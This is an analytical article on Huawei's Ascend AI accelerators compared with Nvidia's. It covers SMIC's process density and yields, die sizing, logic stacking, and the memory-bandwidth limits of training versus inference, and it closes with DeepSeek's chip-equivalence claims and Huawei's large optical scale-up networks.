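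Each repetition adds deposition and etching steps, and extra masks are needed to cut the lines where they should end. Each wafer therefore takes longer to make, and the same equipment finishes fewer wafers each month. A social media post relayed by Wccftech puts the extra cost of SMIC's 5 nm process at about 50%, but its source is anonymous.

The extra steps also create more chances for error. If a temporary line is slightly too wide or out of place, so are the features built from it. In N+3's lowest wire layer, Ahmad and Wagner found widths alternating between 21.5 and 24 nm. TSMC's N6 process reaches 108 MTr/mm², nearly the same density as N+3, and the N6 wires they examined needed at most double patterning.

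SMIC can continue to denser nodes without EUV, but with increasing difficulty and expense. For N+4, it would probably have to use quadruple patterning on one or two more wiring layers to gain about 21% in density. Ahmad and Wagner think each change is plausible by itself, but they expect the combination to take longer and leave less margin for error than the step from N+2 to N+3. They also sketch an N+5 at 164 MTr/mm², which would move some of the wiring to the back of the wafer.

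### Yield and die size

Defects matter more on large dies. If they fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies with no defect is

$$Y = e^{-D \times A}$$

where *A* is the die's area and *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Epoch AI takes the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip made on N+2, and assumes that 70% of the dies work. That gives

$$D = \frac{-\ln 0.70}{1.37\ \text{cm}^2} = 0.26 \text{ defects per cm}^2$$

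The table applies this defect density to larger dies, along with half and double the rate.

| Defects per cm² | 137 mm² | 400 mm² | 665 mm² | 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 84% | 59% | 42% | 35% |
| 0.26 | 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| 0.52 | 49% | 12% | 3% | 2% |

Better yield probably explains why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the 950. At 0.26 defects per cm², SMIC would have to make about 11 of the larger dies to get two good ones, which uses 7,500 mm² of silicon. It would need fewer than six of the smaller dies, which use 2,300 mm². A wafer therefore supplies more than three times as many 950s as 910Cs. Each 950 is slower than a 910C in FP16, but a wafer of 950s still provides about 2.4 times as much FP16 throughput.

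Using two 400 mm² dies instead of one 800 mm² die takes about a third as much silicon for the same working area, because the manufacturer can test the dies first and pair only the good ones.

The 70% figure is an assumption about N+2, but Epoch AI says SMIC makes the 950 on N+3. TrendForce reported around the end of 2025 that N+2 was still China's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process. A higher defect rate on N+3 would strengthen the case for small dies. If the rate doubled from 0.26 to 0.52 defects per cm², a 400 mm² die would go from twice as likely to work as a 665 mm² one to four times as likely.

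However, many defective dies are still usable. The 950 has 36 cores, presumably 18 on each die, and Huawei sells versions with as few as 28. If cores cover 60% of the die and Huawei can switch off up to four per die, about 65% of dies would be usable at 0.26 defects per cm², and just over half of those would be perfect. If Huawei has too few perfect dies to sell the 36-core version widely, its defect density is probably higher than 0.26.

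### Published yield estimates

Most published yield estimates for Chinese accelerators made at SMIC are between 20% and 40%. In February 2025, the *Financial Times* put the 910C's yield at nearly 40%, with a target of 60%, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Three months later, the investment bank Mizuho estimated about 30% (TechNode, 2025). Tom's Hardware puts the yield of Cambricon's chips at 20%.

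A yield is hard to interpret without the die size. According to Tom's Hardware, the Center for Strategic and International Studies cites yields of 25% to 46% for SMIC's 7 nm processes and as little as 20% for 5 nm. A 46% yield means 0.57 defects per cm² if the die is 137 mm², but 0.12 if it is 665 mm².

The 910C estimates are more useful because the die size is known. Yields of 30% to 40% at 665 mm² imply 0.14 to 0.18 defects per cm², which is lower than Epoch AI assumed. But the estimates may count dies with faulty cores switched off as working. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* describes a similar ambiguity in an earlier claim about the 910B, where translations of a Korean report disagreed on whether four out of five chips were useless or merely had defects.

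TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that SMIC's N+3 process would not be viable for data-centre accelerators, because their large dies would yield too poorly. Huawei began selling the 950PR the same month. Its smaller dies reduce the yield problem somewhat, but sales alone do not show that SMIC makes them at a reasonable cost.

### Who made the 910C's dies

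The 910C yields are also uncertain because SMIC did not make all the dies. Huawei obtained many of them from TSMC through Sophgo, another Chinese chip company, in breach of US export controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number from TSMC at more than 2.9 million. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that government sources told CSIS it was more than 2 million. A 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two.

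Patel and colleagues' shipment estimates for 2024 and 2025 imply that the finished chips contained about 2 million dies, assuming nearly all the 2024 chips were 910Bs. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. If the same rate applied to all the chips, they would have required about 2.6 million dies. TSMC could have supplied all of these if it made 2.9 million dies, but if it made only 2 million, SMIC would have had to supply about a quarter.

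TSMC probably made most of the dies in the 910Cs shipped by the end of 2025. SMIC made some too, and Patel and colleagues include its dies in their production figures. In September 2025 they expected the stock of TSMC dies to last up to nine more months, so later 910Cs should contain a growing share of SMIC dies. No public count shows which company made the dies in each chip.

Huawei's switch from TSMC to SMIC also helps explain the 950's design. Large dies made sense while Huawei could use TSMC's mature 7 nm process, but they are much more expensive at SMIC.

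### How much of the gap comes from the node

The throughput gap between the 950 and Nvidia's chips is the product of several ratios. The B300 has about twice the 950's logic area, because its two Blackwell logic dies are each close to the maximum size, and its process is about 1.25 times as dense. Dividing the gap by both ratios leaves the contribution of everything else, including circuit design, clock speed and power.

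| | B300 vs 950, FP8 | B300 vs 950, FP4 | Rubin vs 950, FP8 and FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput gap | 4.5× | 6.75× | 17.5× |
| Die area | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Transistor density | 1.25× | 1.25× | 2× |
| Everything else | 1.8× | 2.7× | 4.4× |

The Rubin column is based on the assumption that Rubin's two main dies are as large as Blackwell's. The area ratio is also approximate because the 950 appears to have separate input/output dies, while Blackwell's logic dies include the input/output circuits.

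Density is the smallest factor in today's gap. The H100's 814 mm² die has almost the same area as the 950's two dies together, but the H100 is about twice as fast in FP8, and density explains only a factor of 1.25. Nvidia also stayed on TSMC's 4 nm class from the H100 to the B300, yet the B300's FP4 throughput is 6.8 times the H100's FP8 throughput. The increase came from twice the silicon, a narrower number format and better design.

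But 1.25 understates how much SMIC's limitations hold Huawei back. Newer nodes also use less energy per operation, which lets designers run more circuits at higher speeds within the same power limit. Part of "everything else" is therefore due to the node, although the published figures do not show how much. SMIC's yields are probably also why Huawei uses small dies. Counting both area and density as manufacturing effects gives a factor of 2.5, or about half of the FP4 gap on a logarithmic scale.

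The node matters more for Rubin. The FP4 gap grows 2.6-fold between the B300 and Rubin, and the move to N3P accounts for a factor of 1.6, or about half of the increase. A 950 built on N3P with the same area and design would still reach only about 2 PFLOPS in FP8, and Rubin would be almost nine times as fast.

### Larger dies and larger packages

Huawei originally planned to double throughput in each of the two generations after the 950, a fourfold rise by the 970, and its revised plan targets an even larger increase in FP4. Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on N+3 and the 970 to move to N+4, which is only about 20% denser. Most of the improvement must come from more silicon, better designs or both.

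The 950's dies could double in size before reaching the manufacturing limit of about 850 mm², but at 0.26 defects per cm², their yield would fall from 35% to 12%. SMIC would have to halve its defect density to make 800 mm² dies at the yield of today's 400 mm² dies. Nvidia has already reached the size limit, so it cannot gain much more from larger dies.

Huawei could instead put four 400 mm² dies in a package. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* argues that smaller dies with advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes. But this moves the difficulty to assembly. If 75% of two-die packages survive assembly and a four-die package has twice as many chances to fail, only 56% of four-die packages will survive (0.75²). Each failure also wastes more good logic and scarce memory.

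China has experienced packaging companies, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, so advanced packaging is a more promising route than catching up in lithography. But Nvidia is using it too. TSMC plans packages with 5.5 times the area of a maximum-size die in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. These areas include memory and input/output dies as well as logic.

### Stacking logic vertically

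In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It announced the technique in May as part of a strategy to shorten signal travel time instead of relying on smaller transistors (Huawei, 2026). Two dies face each other, and tiny copper pads join their wiring directly. This "hybrid bonding" allows far more connections than the solder bumps used in HBM. A signal can cross to the other die instead of travelling along a long wire, which saves time and energy.

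The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip that Huawei launched in September (TechNode, 2026). Each of its two dies measures about 121 mm², according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Huawei says stacking raised density, by its own measure, from 155 to 238 MTr/mm². That figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. When the area of both layers is counted, density fell to 119 MTr/mm². Stacking therefore fits more transistors into a package but doesn't reduce the number of wafers needed.

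It is also debatable how much logic Huawei has stacked. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, adds that the major blocks span both dies, with most of the fastest core's execution units above and its caches below. The upper die appears to use N+3 and the lower one N+2. About 80,000 vertical connections take up 8% of the lower die's usable area. The Kirin therefore shows that Huawei can bond memory closely to logic, but it is weaker evidence that Huawei can stack two layers of dense arithmetic units.

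An accelerator produces much more heat per unit area than a phone chip. A phone chip draws about 10 W, or 0.08 W/mm² for a die of about 125 mm², while an accelerator drawing 600 W across 800 mm² produces 0.75 W/mm² before any stacking. A second layer of logic would add heat that has to escape through the first.

Yield is another obstacle. If the manufacturer bonds whole wafers before separating the dies, it cannot match good dies with good ones. A stack of two 400 mm² dies then has the same 12% yield as a single 800 mm² die, before counting bonding failures. Testing the dies first and bonding them individually avoids this, and Epoch AI lists the machines this requires as not export-controlled. Export controls cover some of the tools for making vertical connections, and these controls will matter more if Huawei adds a third layer.

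Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in accelerators starting with the Ascend 990, around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Using it in phones first gives Huawei several years to improve the process on small, cool dies. Nvidia, however, should introduce stacked logic with Feynman in 2028.

Epoch AI suggests that LogicFolding could let Huawei match the density of TSMC's best single-layer processes until 2030. That seems to depend on how Huawei measures density, which gives 292 MTr/mm² for its 2030 phone chip. Ahmad and Wagner convert Huawei's roadmap to the standard measure and get 215, slightly below the 224 that Rubin gets from a single layer of N3P. Feynman would get more than 500 from two layers of A16.

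## How training chips and inference chips differ

Denser or stacked logic raises a chip's peak arithmetic throughput, but this helps decode (generating the answer) much less than training or prefill (processing the prompt), because decode depends mostly on memory bandwidth. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory can therefore process long prompts quickly but still generate answers slowly.

### Arithmetic intensity

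Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a workload does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Take one layer of a model whose weights form a square matrix with *n* rows and *n* columns, at one byte per number (FP8). To process *b* tokens together, the chip does 2*bn*² operations. It reads *n*² bytes of weights and *bn* bytes of input, and writes *bn* bytes of output. The intensity is therefore

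$$I = \frac{2bn^2}{n^2 + 2bn} = \frac{2b}{1 + 2b/n}$$

With *n* = 8,192, the chip performs 2 operations per byte for one token, about 64 for 32 tokens, about 480 for 256 and about 5,500 for 8,192. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token, so the intensity is roughly 2*b* as long as the number of tokens, *b*, is much smaller than *n*.

In pre-training, each chip usually processes thousands of tokens at a time. Prefill is similar when the prompt is long. In decode, each user adds one new token per step, so *b* is the number of users the chip serves at once.

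The time for a piece of work is at least the longer of the time for the arithmetic and the time for the memory transfers:

$$t \ge \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak throughput}},\ \frac{\text{bytes}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

A chip's balance point is its peak throughput divided by its memory bandwidth. Arithmetic and memory access take equal time when a workload's arithmetic intensity matches this ratio. Memory limits workloads with a lower intensity, and arithmetic limits those with a higher one. The table gives balance points in FP8 and roughly how many tokens must share each reading of the weights to reach them.

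| Chip | FP8 (PFLOPS) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Balance point (operations per byte) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.30 | 4.0 | 74 | 37 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 4.0 | 250 | 125 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.98 | 3.35 | 590 | 295 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4.5–5 | 8.0 | 560–625 | 280–310 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 | 1.6 | 625 | 310 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 19.2–22 | 800–910 | 400–455 |

The Ascend rows use Huawei's announced figures. The Atlas 350 card has only 0.80 PFLOPS of compute and, according to TrendForce, 1.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so its balance point is about 570 FLOPs per byte. Tom's Hardware lists Rubin's memory bandwidth as 19.2 TB/s, while Epoch AI lists it as 22 TB/s.

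Pre-training and long-prompt processing have a higher arithmetic intensity than every balance point in the table, so peak throughput is a reasonable first guide to a chip's speed on both. Decode can be limited by either compute or memory bandwidth, but two features of modern models usually make memory bandwidth the limit.

The mixture-of-experts design divides many layers into separate blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. With 256 users, the average expert gets fewer than five tokens per step, so the intensity is only about 9. The system would have to process about 7,000 tokens at once to give each expert the 125 tokens that a 950DT needs.

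The other is the KV cache. Each user has a separate cache, so extra users add bytes as fast as they add operations, and batching doesn't help.

### The H20: fast memory, slow arithmetic

Nvidia's H20 has 15% of the H100's FP8 throughput but about 20% more memory bandwidth. The export rules at the time did not limit memory bandwidth.

Whether memory bandwidth or compute limits decoding depends on how many users a chip serves at once. For a hypothetical model with 30 billion weights in FP8, each decode step reads 30 GB of weights, which takes the H20 7.5 ms at 4 TB/s. Each token needs about 60 billion operations, which take 0.2 ms. Generating one token for each of 32 users therefore takes 6.5 ms of arithmetic, less than the time spent reading weights, but for 256 users it takes 52 ms. The table repeats this calculation for other chips, assuming peak throughput and bandwidth and ignoring the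 KV cache.

| Chip | Decode step, 32 users | Decode step, 256 users | Prefill, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 7.5 ms | 52 ms | 1.6 s |
| Nvidia H100 | 9.0 ms | 9.0 ms | 0.24 s |
| Ascend 950PR | 19 ms | 19 ms | 0.48 s |
| Ascend 950DT | 7.5 ms | 15 ms | 0.48 s |
| Nvidia B300 | 3.8 ms | 3.8 ms | 0.11 s |

The H20 decodes faster than the H100 with 32 users but almost six times slower with 256, and it takes nearly seven times as long to process the prompt. Counting an H20 as 0.15 H100e is therefore fair for training but far too low for decode with few users. A large KV cache would also help the H20 relative to the H100, because reading the cache depends on memory bandwidth.

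Huawei's claim that its Atlas 350 is 2.8 times as fast as the H20 may rest on FP8 figures, since the card has 2.7 times the H20's dense FP8 throughput. TrendForce also relays claims that it has 1.16 times the H20's memory capacity and is up to 60% faster at multimodal generation, at 1.5 times the power. But the Atlas has only 35% of the H20's memory bandwidth, so the H20 should be almost three times as fast in decode with few users.

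### What training needs besides arithmetic

A chip that runs a model has to store the weights and the KV cache. Training also has to store the gradients and the optimiser state, the running record that the training software uses to decide how far to move each weight. A common setup needs 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 bytes for the weight in a 16-bit format
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
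- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients

Training a 70-billion-parameter model then takes 1,120 GB of memory, compared with 70 GB to run it in FP8. That would nearly fill eight 144 GB 950DTs, before storing the intermediate results needed to calculate gradients. Huawei also lists a 96 GB version of the 950DT with the same bandwidth, which Epoch AI assumes is the one shipping in 2026. The model would need 12 of these. Developers can shrink the optimiser state or recalculate intermediate results as needed, but memory is still a constraint. The Chinese delivery company Meituan named it as the main bottleneck in its large training run on domestic chips, according to Cunningham.

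Training keeps a precise copy of the weights because individual updates are often tiny. In BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1 again. A thousand such updates in a row would leave the weight at 1, when they should double it. An inference chip never updates the weights, so its designers can give more of the circuitry to low-precision formats.

Training also depends more on fast links across the whole cluster. For inference, an operator can run many independent copies of a model, each on a small group of chips.

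Huawei recommends the 950DT over the 950PR for training, which Xu says needs high memory and interconnect bandwidth. Both versions have the same 2 TB/s of interconnect, and the large matrix multiplications in training do enough operations per byte to be well above even the 950PR's balance point. The 950DT's advantage must therefore come mostly from the rest of the training step. Updating the weights and normalising intermediate results involve only a few operations per byte, and experts that receive few tokens can also leave the chip waiting for memory.

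If arithmetic limits 85% of the time a 950DT spends on a training step and memory limits the other 15%, the same step would take about 1.2 times as long on a 950PR, which has the same arithmetic throughput but 40% of the bandwidth (0.85 + 0.15 × 2.5). It would take about three times as long on an H20, which has the same bandwidth as the 950DT but 30% of the arithmetic throughput. If that split is roughly right, the 950PR is a usable training chip, and a much better one than the H20. Its lower bandwidth would slow it more in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time in decode.

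### Why Huawei makes two versions

The 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die with different memory. The 950PR has 128 GB of low-cost memory that Huawei calls HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT has up to 144 GB of faster memory called HiZQ 2.0.

Xu presents the split as a way to match chips to workloads. AI agents work with ever longer contexts, so the chips have to process more input before they produce the first new token. This step and the recommendation systems used in shops and social media both need a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. Customers with these workloads can save money by buying chips with cheaper memory.

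Epoch AI accepts that the 950PR suits prefill but thinks Huawei designed it that way because HBM was scarce. CXMT made very little HBM at the start of 2026, when the 950PR was going into volume production, but it had plenty of LPDDR. The 950DT was due later in the year, when CXMT expected to be making more HBM. Huawei could not use its stockpile of older Samsung HBM instead, because the 16 GB stacks don't match the 950DT's design.

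A memory shortage has pushed the 950DT's price above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, according to a Reuters report cited by Inc. Russia. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, which would give the chip the same bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300. At the higher price, the 950DT provides only about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300, and the B300's advantage in FP4 throughput per dollar grows from 3.4 times to about 6 times.

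Huawei probably chose its memory and launch order because of scarcity. Otherwise, it is hard to see why a company trying to replace Nvidia in training would launch its training chip nine months after its prefill chip, the 950PR. Customers would still buy the 950PR because it suits prefill work.

The next generation looks more like deliberate specialisation. Tom's Hardware lists 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s for the 960DT and 192 GB at 2.4 TB/s for the 960PR. Both have the same FP8 throughput, so their balance points are about 210 and 830. These differ by a factor of four, compared with 2.5 for the 950 pair.

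This time the chips also differ in arithmetic throughput. The 960PR has twice the 960DT's FP4 throughput, so Huawei must be using different dies or enabling different parts of the same one. A memory shortage alone wouldn't explain that. Huawei has also changed the release order, and the DT version is now due first. It told its September conference that it expects many Chinese developers to start training on 950DT systems next year, which would be a good reason for the switch. It presumably also expects to have enough fast memory for a launch, though perhaps not for large volumes.

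### Specialised chips from other companies

Nvidia already sells a chip much like the 950PR, according to Epoch AI, which suspects that some American laboratories use it for prefill. The chip is the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a professional graphics card with 2 PFLOPS of FP4 compute and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth from its GDDR7 graphics memory.

In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a dedicated prefill chip with 128 GB of GDDR7 and no HBM. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) called it a game changer, arguing that operators get the full benefit of running prefill and decode on separate machines only if each phase has suitable hardware. Lockwood's *Rubin CPX* lists the chip at 30 PFLOPS in FP4 and assumes that this figure is for sparse computation.

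Nvidia then left the CPX out of its main presentation in March 2026 and promoted a decode chip instead (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap*, 2026). Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre computing business, told journalists that the company had shelved the CPX to ship the decode chip first (transcript in Tom's Hardware, *GTC 2026*, 2026). But according to ServeTheHome, Nvidia never officially cancelled the CPX.

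The supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo says Nvidia has restarted the CPX project and plans to begin production in the first quarter of 2027, according to 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*. The new version would use HBM4 and have nearly the throughput of a standard Rubin. Nvidia would recommend one CPX for every Rubin, with the CPX building the KV cache and sending it to the Rubin for decode. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) gives the new chip 288 GB of memory, which is the standard Rubin's capacity. 李's figure of 168 GB is more likely, because it matches the 1.34 TB that Kuo gives for a tray of eight.

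The decode chip that replaced the CPX, the Groq 3 LPU, keeps its data in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the logic die. A rack of 256 LPUs has 128 GB of SRAM and 40 PB/s of bandwidth, according to 3DTested, or about 156 TB/s per chip. Each LPU delivers 1.23 PFLOPS in FP8, so its balance point is only about 8 operations per byte, and a few tokens at a time can keep its arithmetic units busy. The LPUs' drawback is their small capacity, since a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would fill eight racks. NVIDIA therefore pairs them with Rubin GPUs, and the two chips compute each layer together. The LPU racks were in full production by August 2026.

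Google has split its eighth-generation TPUs into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, and Microsoft designed its Maia 200 for inference. Amazon started with separate lines, Inferentia for inference and Trainium for training, but now relies on Trainium for both. In October, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis described Trainium as having become good for training after first becoming known for inference.

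These companies can all buy foreign HBM, so they specialise their chips mostly by choice. They still face shortages, though. Nvidia is testing versions of Rubin Ultra with as little as 192 GB of memory, down from the 1 TB it first announced, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Nvidia's decision to move the CPX to HBM4 during a shortage suggests that cheap memory was not the chip's main attraction. That makes Huawei's workload argument more credible, even if scarcity shaped the 950PR.

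### Do four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip?

According to a leaked transcript of a private discussion, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in July 2026 that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek then paused a fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated that the discussion had become public. That makes the transcript more credible but doesn't confirm its wording.

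Cunningham tested the four-to-one ratio with a model of both companies' systems. The answer depends on the workload:

| Measure | Huawei chips per Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Raw compute and delivered inference | 3–5 |
| Delivered training | 8–10 |

The GB300 is a B300 in a system with Nvidia's own CPUs. The two-to-one memory ratio applies only to the 950DT, which was not yet on sale in July. The 950PR has a fifth of the B300's memory bandwidth, so if DeepSeek's allocation included many 950PRs, the ratio understates Nvidia's advantage.

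For inference, Cunningham estimates that a GB300 delivers 2.9 to 3.3 times the throughput of a 950DT, and that both use about the same energy per token. In the simple 30-billion-parameter example, the B300 is twice as fast as the 950DT in decode with 32 users, about four times as fast with 256, and 4.5 times as fast in prefill.

DeepSeek has since published about two hours of measurements from its own service, which are better evidence than either calculation. *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that each 950DT produced about 42% as many tokens in decode as a Blackwell chip, so it would take about 2.4 of them to match one Blackwell. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* puts the figure at about 30%, or 3.3 chips per Blackwell, when both chips respond equally fast to each user. The comparison at equal speed is fairer because an operator can usually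 raise a chip's total output by serving more users at once and making each wait longer.

In prefill, the Blackwell chip processed 77,740 tokens per second, about three times the 950DT's 26,030. The gap in peak FP8 throughput is wider, so the Blackwell chip must have used a smaller share of its peak. DeepSeek's work on Huawei's software probably helps explain this. An update on 1 December raised the 950DT's decode speed from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second, partly by spreading the model's experts over 64 chips instead of 32. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes an exchange in which Huawei supplies computing power that DeepSeek cannot otherwise buy, and DeepSeek supplies demanding workloads and engineering. Other customers may not get the same results.

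The gap between two cards also depends on load. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, compares two cards, one with 17.9% of the other's peak throughput. The weaker card was 7% behind with 8 users and 64% behind with 256. With 8 users, fixed delays probably take up much of the time on both cards, and faster arithmetic does little to shorten them.

The training estimate is much less certain. The B300 has 4.4 to 4.8 times the FP8 throughput of the best 950DT, so a ratio of eight to ten requires Nvidia's cluster to turn about twice as large a share of its peak throughput into useful training. Cunningham assumes a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU, the share of peak throughput that goes into the model's own calculations) of 30% for Huawei, based on a tuned run on about 6,000 older Ascends. Cunningham also assumes that a large domestic training run makes progress 40% to 75% of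 the time, with the rest lost to failures, restarts and delays, which gives Huawei an overall efficiency of 12% to 22.5%.

Cunningham leaves the full calculation to a companion piece, so this is a rough reconstruction. If an Nvidia cluster reaches 40% MFU and makes progress 90% of the time, its overall efficiency is 36%. That is 1.6 to 3 times Huawei's, which gives a training ratio of about 7 to 14. Eight to ten is well inside that range, but the result depends mostly on the reliability of a large 950DT cluster, which nobody has published yet.

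Cunningham also applies the same range to the older 910C, but the range cannot be exact for that chip. The 910C has no FP8 units, so its gap with the B300 depends on which number format the B300 uses. Doubling the raw gap to allow for the 910C's lower efficiency gives about 12 to 13 to one when the B300 trains in FP8, but only 6 to 7 to one when both chips train in 16 bits.

Liang's four-to-one ratio was therefore reasonable for inference in July and is now somewhat pessimistic for the 950DT running DeepSeek's own software. It is much too optimistic for pre-training. At Cunningham's ratios, DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips would do the training work of 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

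## Joining many weaker chips into one system

Thousands of chips can train a large model together only if they exchange data quickly enough. Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting far more chips on one fast network than Nvidia does.

### Why training chips keep exchanging data

Developers split the training of a large model across chips in several ways at once. In data parallelism, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train it on different text. After each batch, they add up their gradients so the copies stay identical. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each weight matrix. Each computes part of a layer's output, and they have to combine the parts before the next layer can start.

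Tensor parallelism produces especially heavy traffic. Suppose eight chips train a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers on 8,192 tokens, and the model represents each token by 8,192 numbers of 16 bits. A layer's output is then 134 MB. The chips combine a block of that size about four times per layer, counting the backward pass, and each time a chip sends about 1.75 times the size of the block:

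$$80 \times 4 \times 1.75 \times 0.134\ \text{GB} \approx 75\ \text{GB}$$

A B300 takes about 0.19 seconds to do its share of the arithmetic. Sending the data takes 0.08 seconds at 0.9 TB/s, the speed inside Nvidia's 72-chip rack, but 0.75 seconds at 0.1 TB/s, the speed between racks. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up domain. Gradients can cross the slower network because chips exchange them only once per batch and can start the exchange before they finish calculating.

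Slower chips need less bandwidth from their links. The best 950DT would take 0.79 seconds for the same arithmetic, and its links are slightly faster than the B300's. But it takes at least four 950DTs to match one B300, and splitting the work among more chips adds traffic between them.

### Nvidia's racks and Huawei's SuperPoDs

Huawei calls its scale-up domains SuperPoDs. The Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei's cloud business rents it as CloudMatrix 384. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI. The link speeds count one direction only, so they are half the advertised figures, which usually add both directions.

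| System | Chips per domain | One-way bandwidth per chip | Links | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | copper | shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | copper | due in late 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 TB/s | copper and optical | expected 2028 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | mainly optical | shipping |
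| Huawei Atlas 950 | up to 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | optical | shipping in smaller versions |
| Huawei Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 1.1 TB/s | optical | planned for Q3 2027 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | up to 15,488 | 1.1 TB/s | optical | planned for Q4 2027 |

CloudMatrix 384 makes up for slow links by using more chips. It has 5.3 times as many as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, and together they can send 2.1 times as much data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The article also gives a total internal bandwidth of 5.5 Pb/s, but that is five times what the chips can send. That figure adds up the ratings of all 6,912 optical modules, which counts every optical link twice because each has a module at both ends.

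Nvidia can use copper because its domain fits in one rack. Copper cables can join two cabinets at most, Xu said in the 2025 keynote, and a full Atlas 950 fills 160 cabinets. Optical links reach much further, but they have been less reliable and use a lot of power. For the Atlas 960E, Huawei plans to move the optics next to the chips. According to Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), about 5,500 of its new optical units would replace 48,000 ordinary modules and save more than 550 kW, which works out to about 134 W per accelerator.

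### What Huawei had shipped by December 2026

In September, Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) reported more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 systems in use, up from about 300 a year earlier. It also described the Atlas 950 as being in large-scale commercial use.

The publicly known Atlas 950 systems have far fewer than 8,192 chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei showed one with 1,024 in July. A Shanghai cluster that Huawei launched with China Telecom in September has room for up to 1,024 950DTs, according to ServerNews. Another cluster, in Shantou, cost 1 billion yuan. At the reported price of 250,000 yuan per chip, that would buy at most 4,000 950DTs, with nothing left for buildings or networking. In mid-November, Huawei's *Showcasing AI-Driven Grid Transformation* (2026) still gave 8,192 as the number of chips a fully configured system "can support".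 A customer may have a larger, undisclosed system, but there is no good evidence of one yet.

Huawei plans to release the Atlas 960E in the third quarter of 2027, according to Webtekno's *Huawei'den Dev Yapay Zekâ Modelleri İçin Yeni Süper Bilgisayar Sistemi* (2026). It should deliver 8 EFLOPS in FP8, matching a full Atlas 950 with half the chips. TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD aims to surpass Nvidia AI hardware in China* still lists the 15,488-chip Atlas 960 on Huawei's roadmap.

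### Non-blocking and layered networks

Nvidia's NVL72 rack has a non-blocking network, so any chip can reach any other at full speed even when all 72 are sending at once. Engineers check this with the bisection bandwidth, which is how much data one half of a system can send to the other half per second. In an NVL72, the 36 chips in one half can send 0.9 TB/s each, and the network can carry the combined 32 TB/s to the other half. Epoch AI describes CloudMatrix 384 as non-blocking too, though at a lower speed per chip.

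Huawei cannot do the same for 8,192 chips. It connects 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods through another layer of switches. Each chip can put 1 TB/s into this network. But data for a distant chip passes through layers that also carry other chips' traffic and may arrive much more slowly. The 1,024-chip systems seen so far are the size of one pod, so they presumably don't use the top layer.

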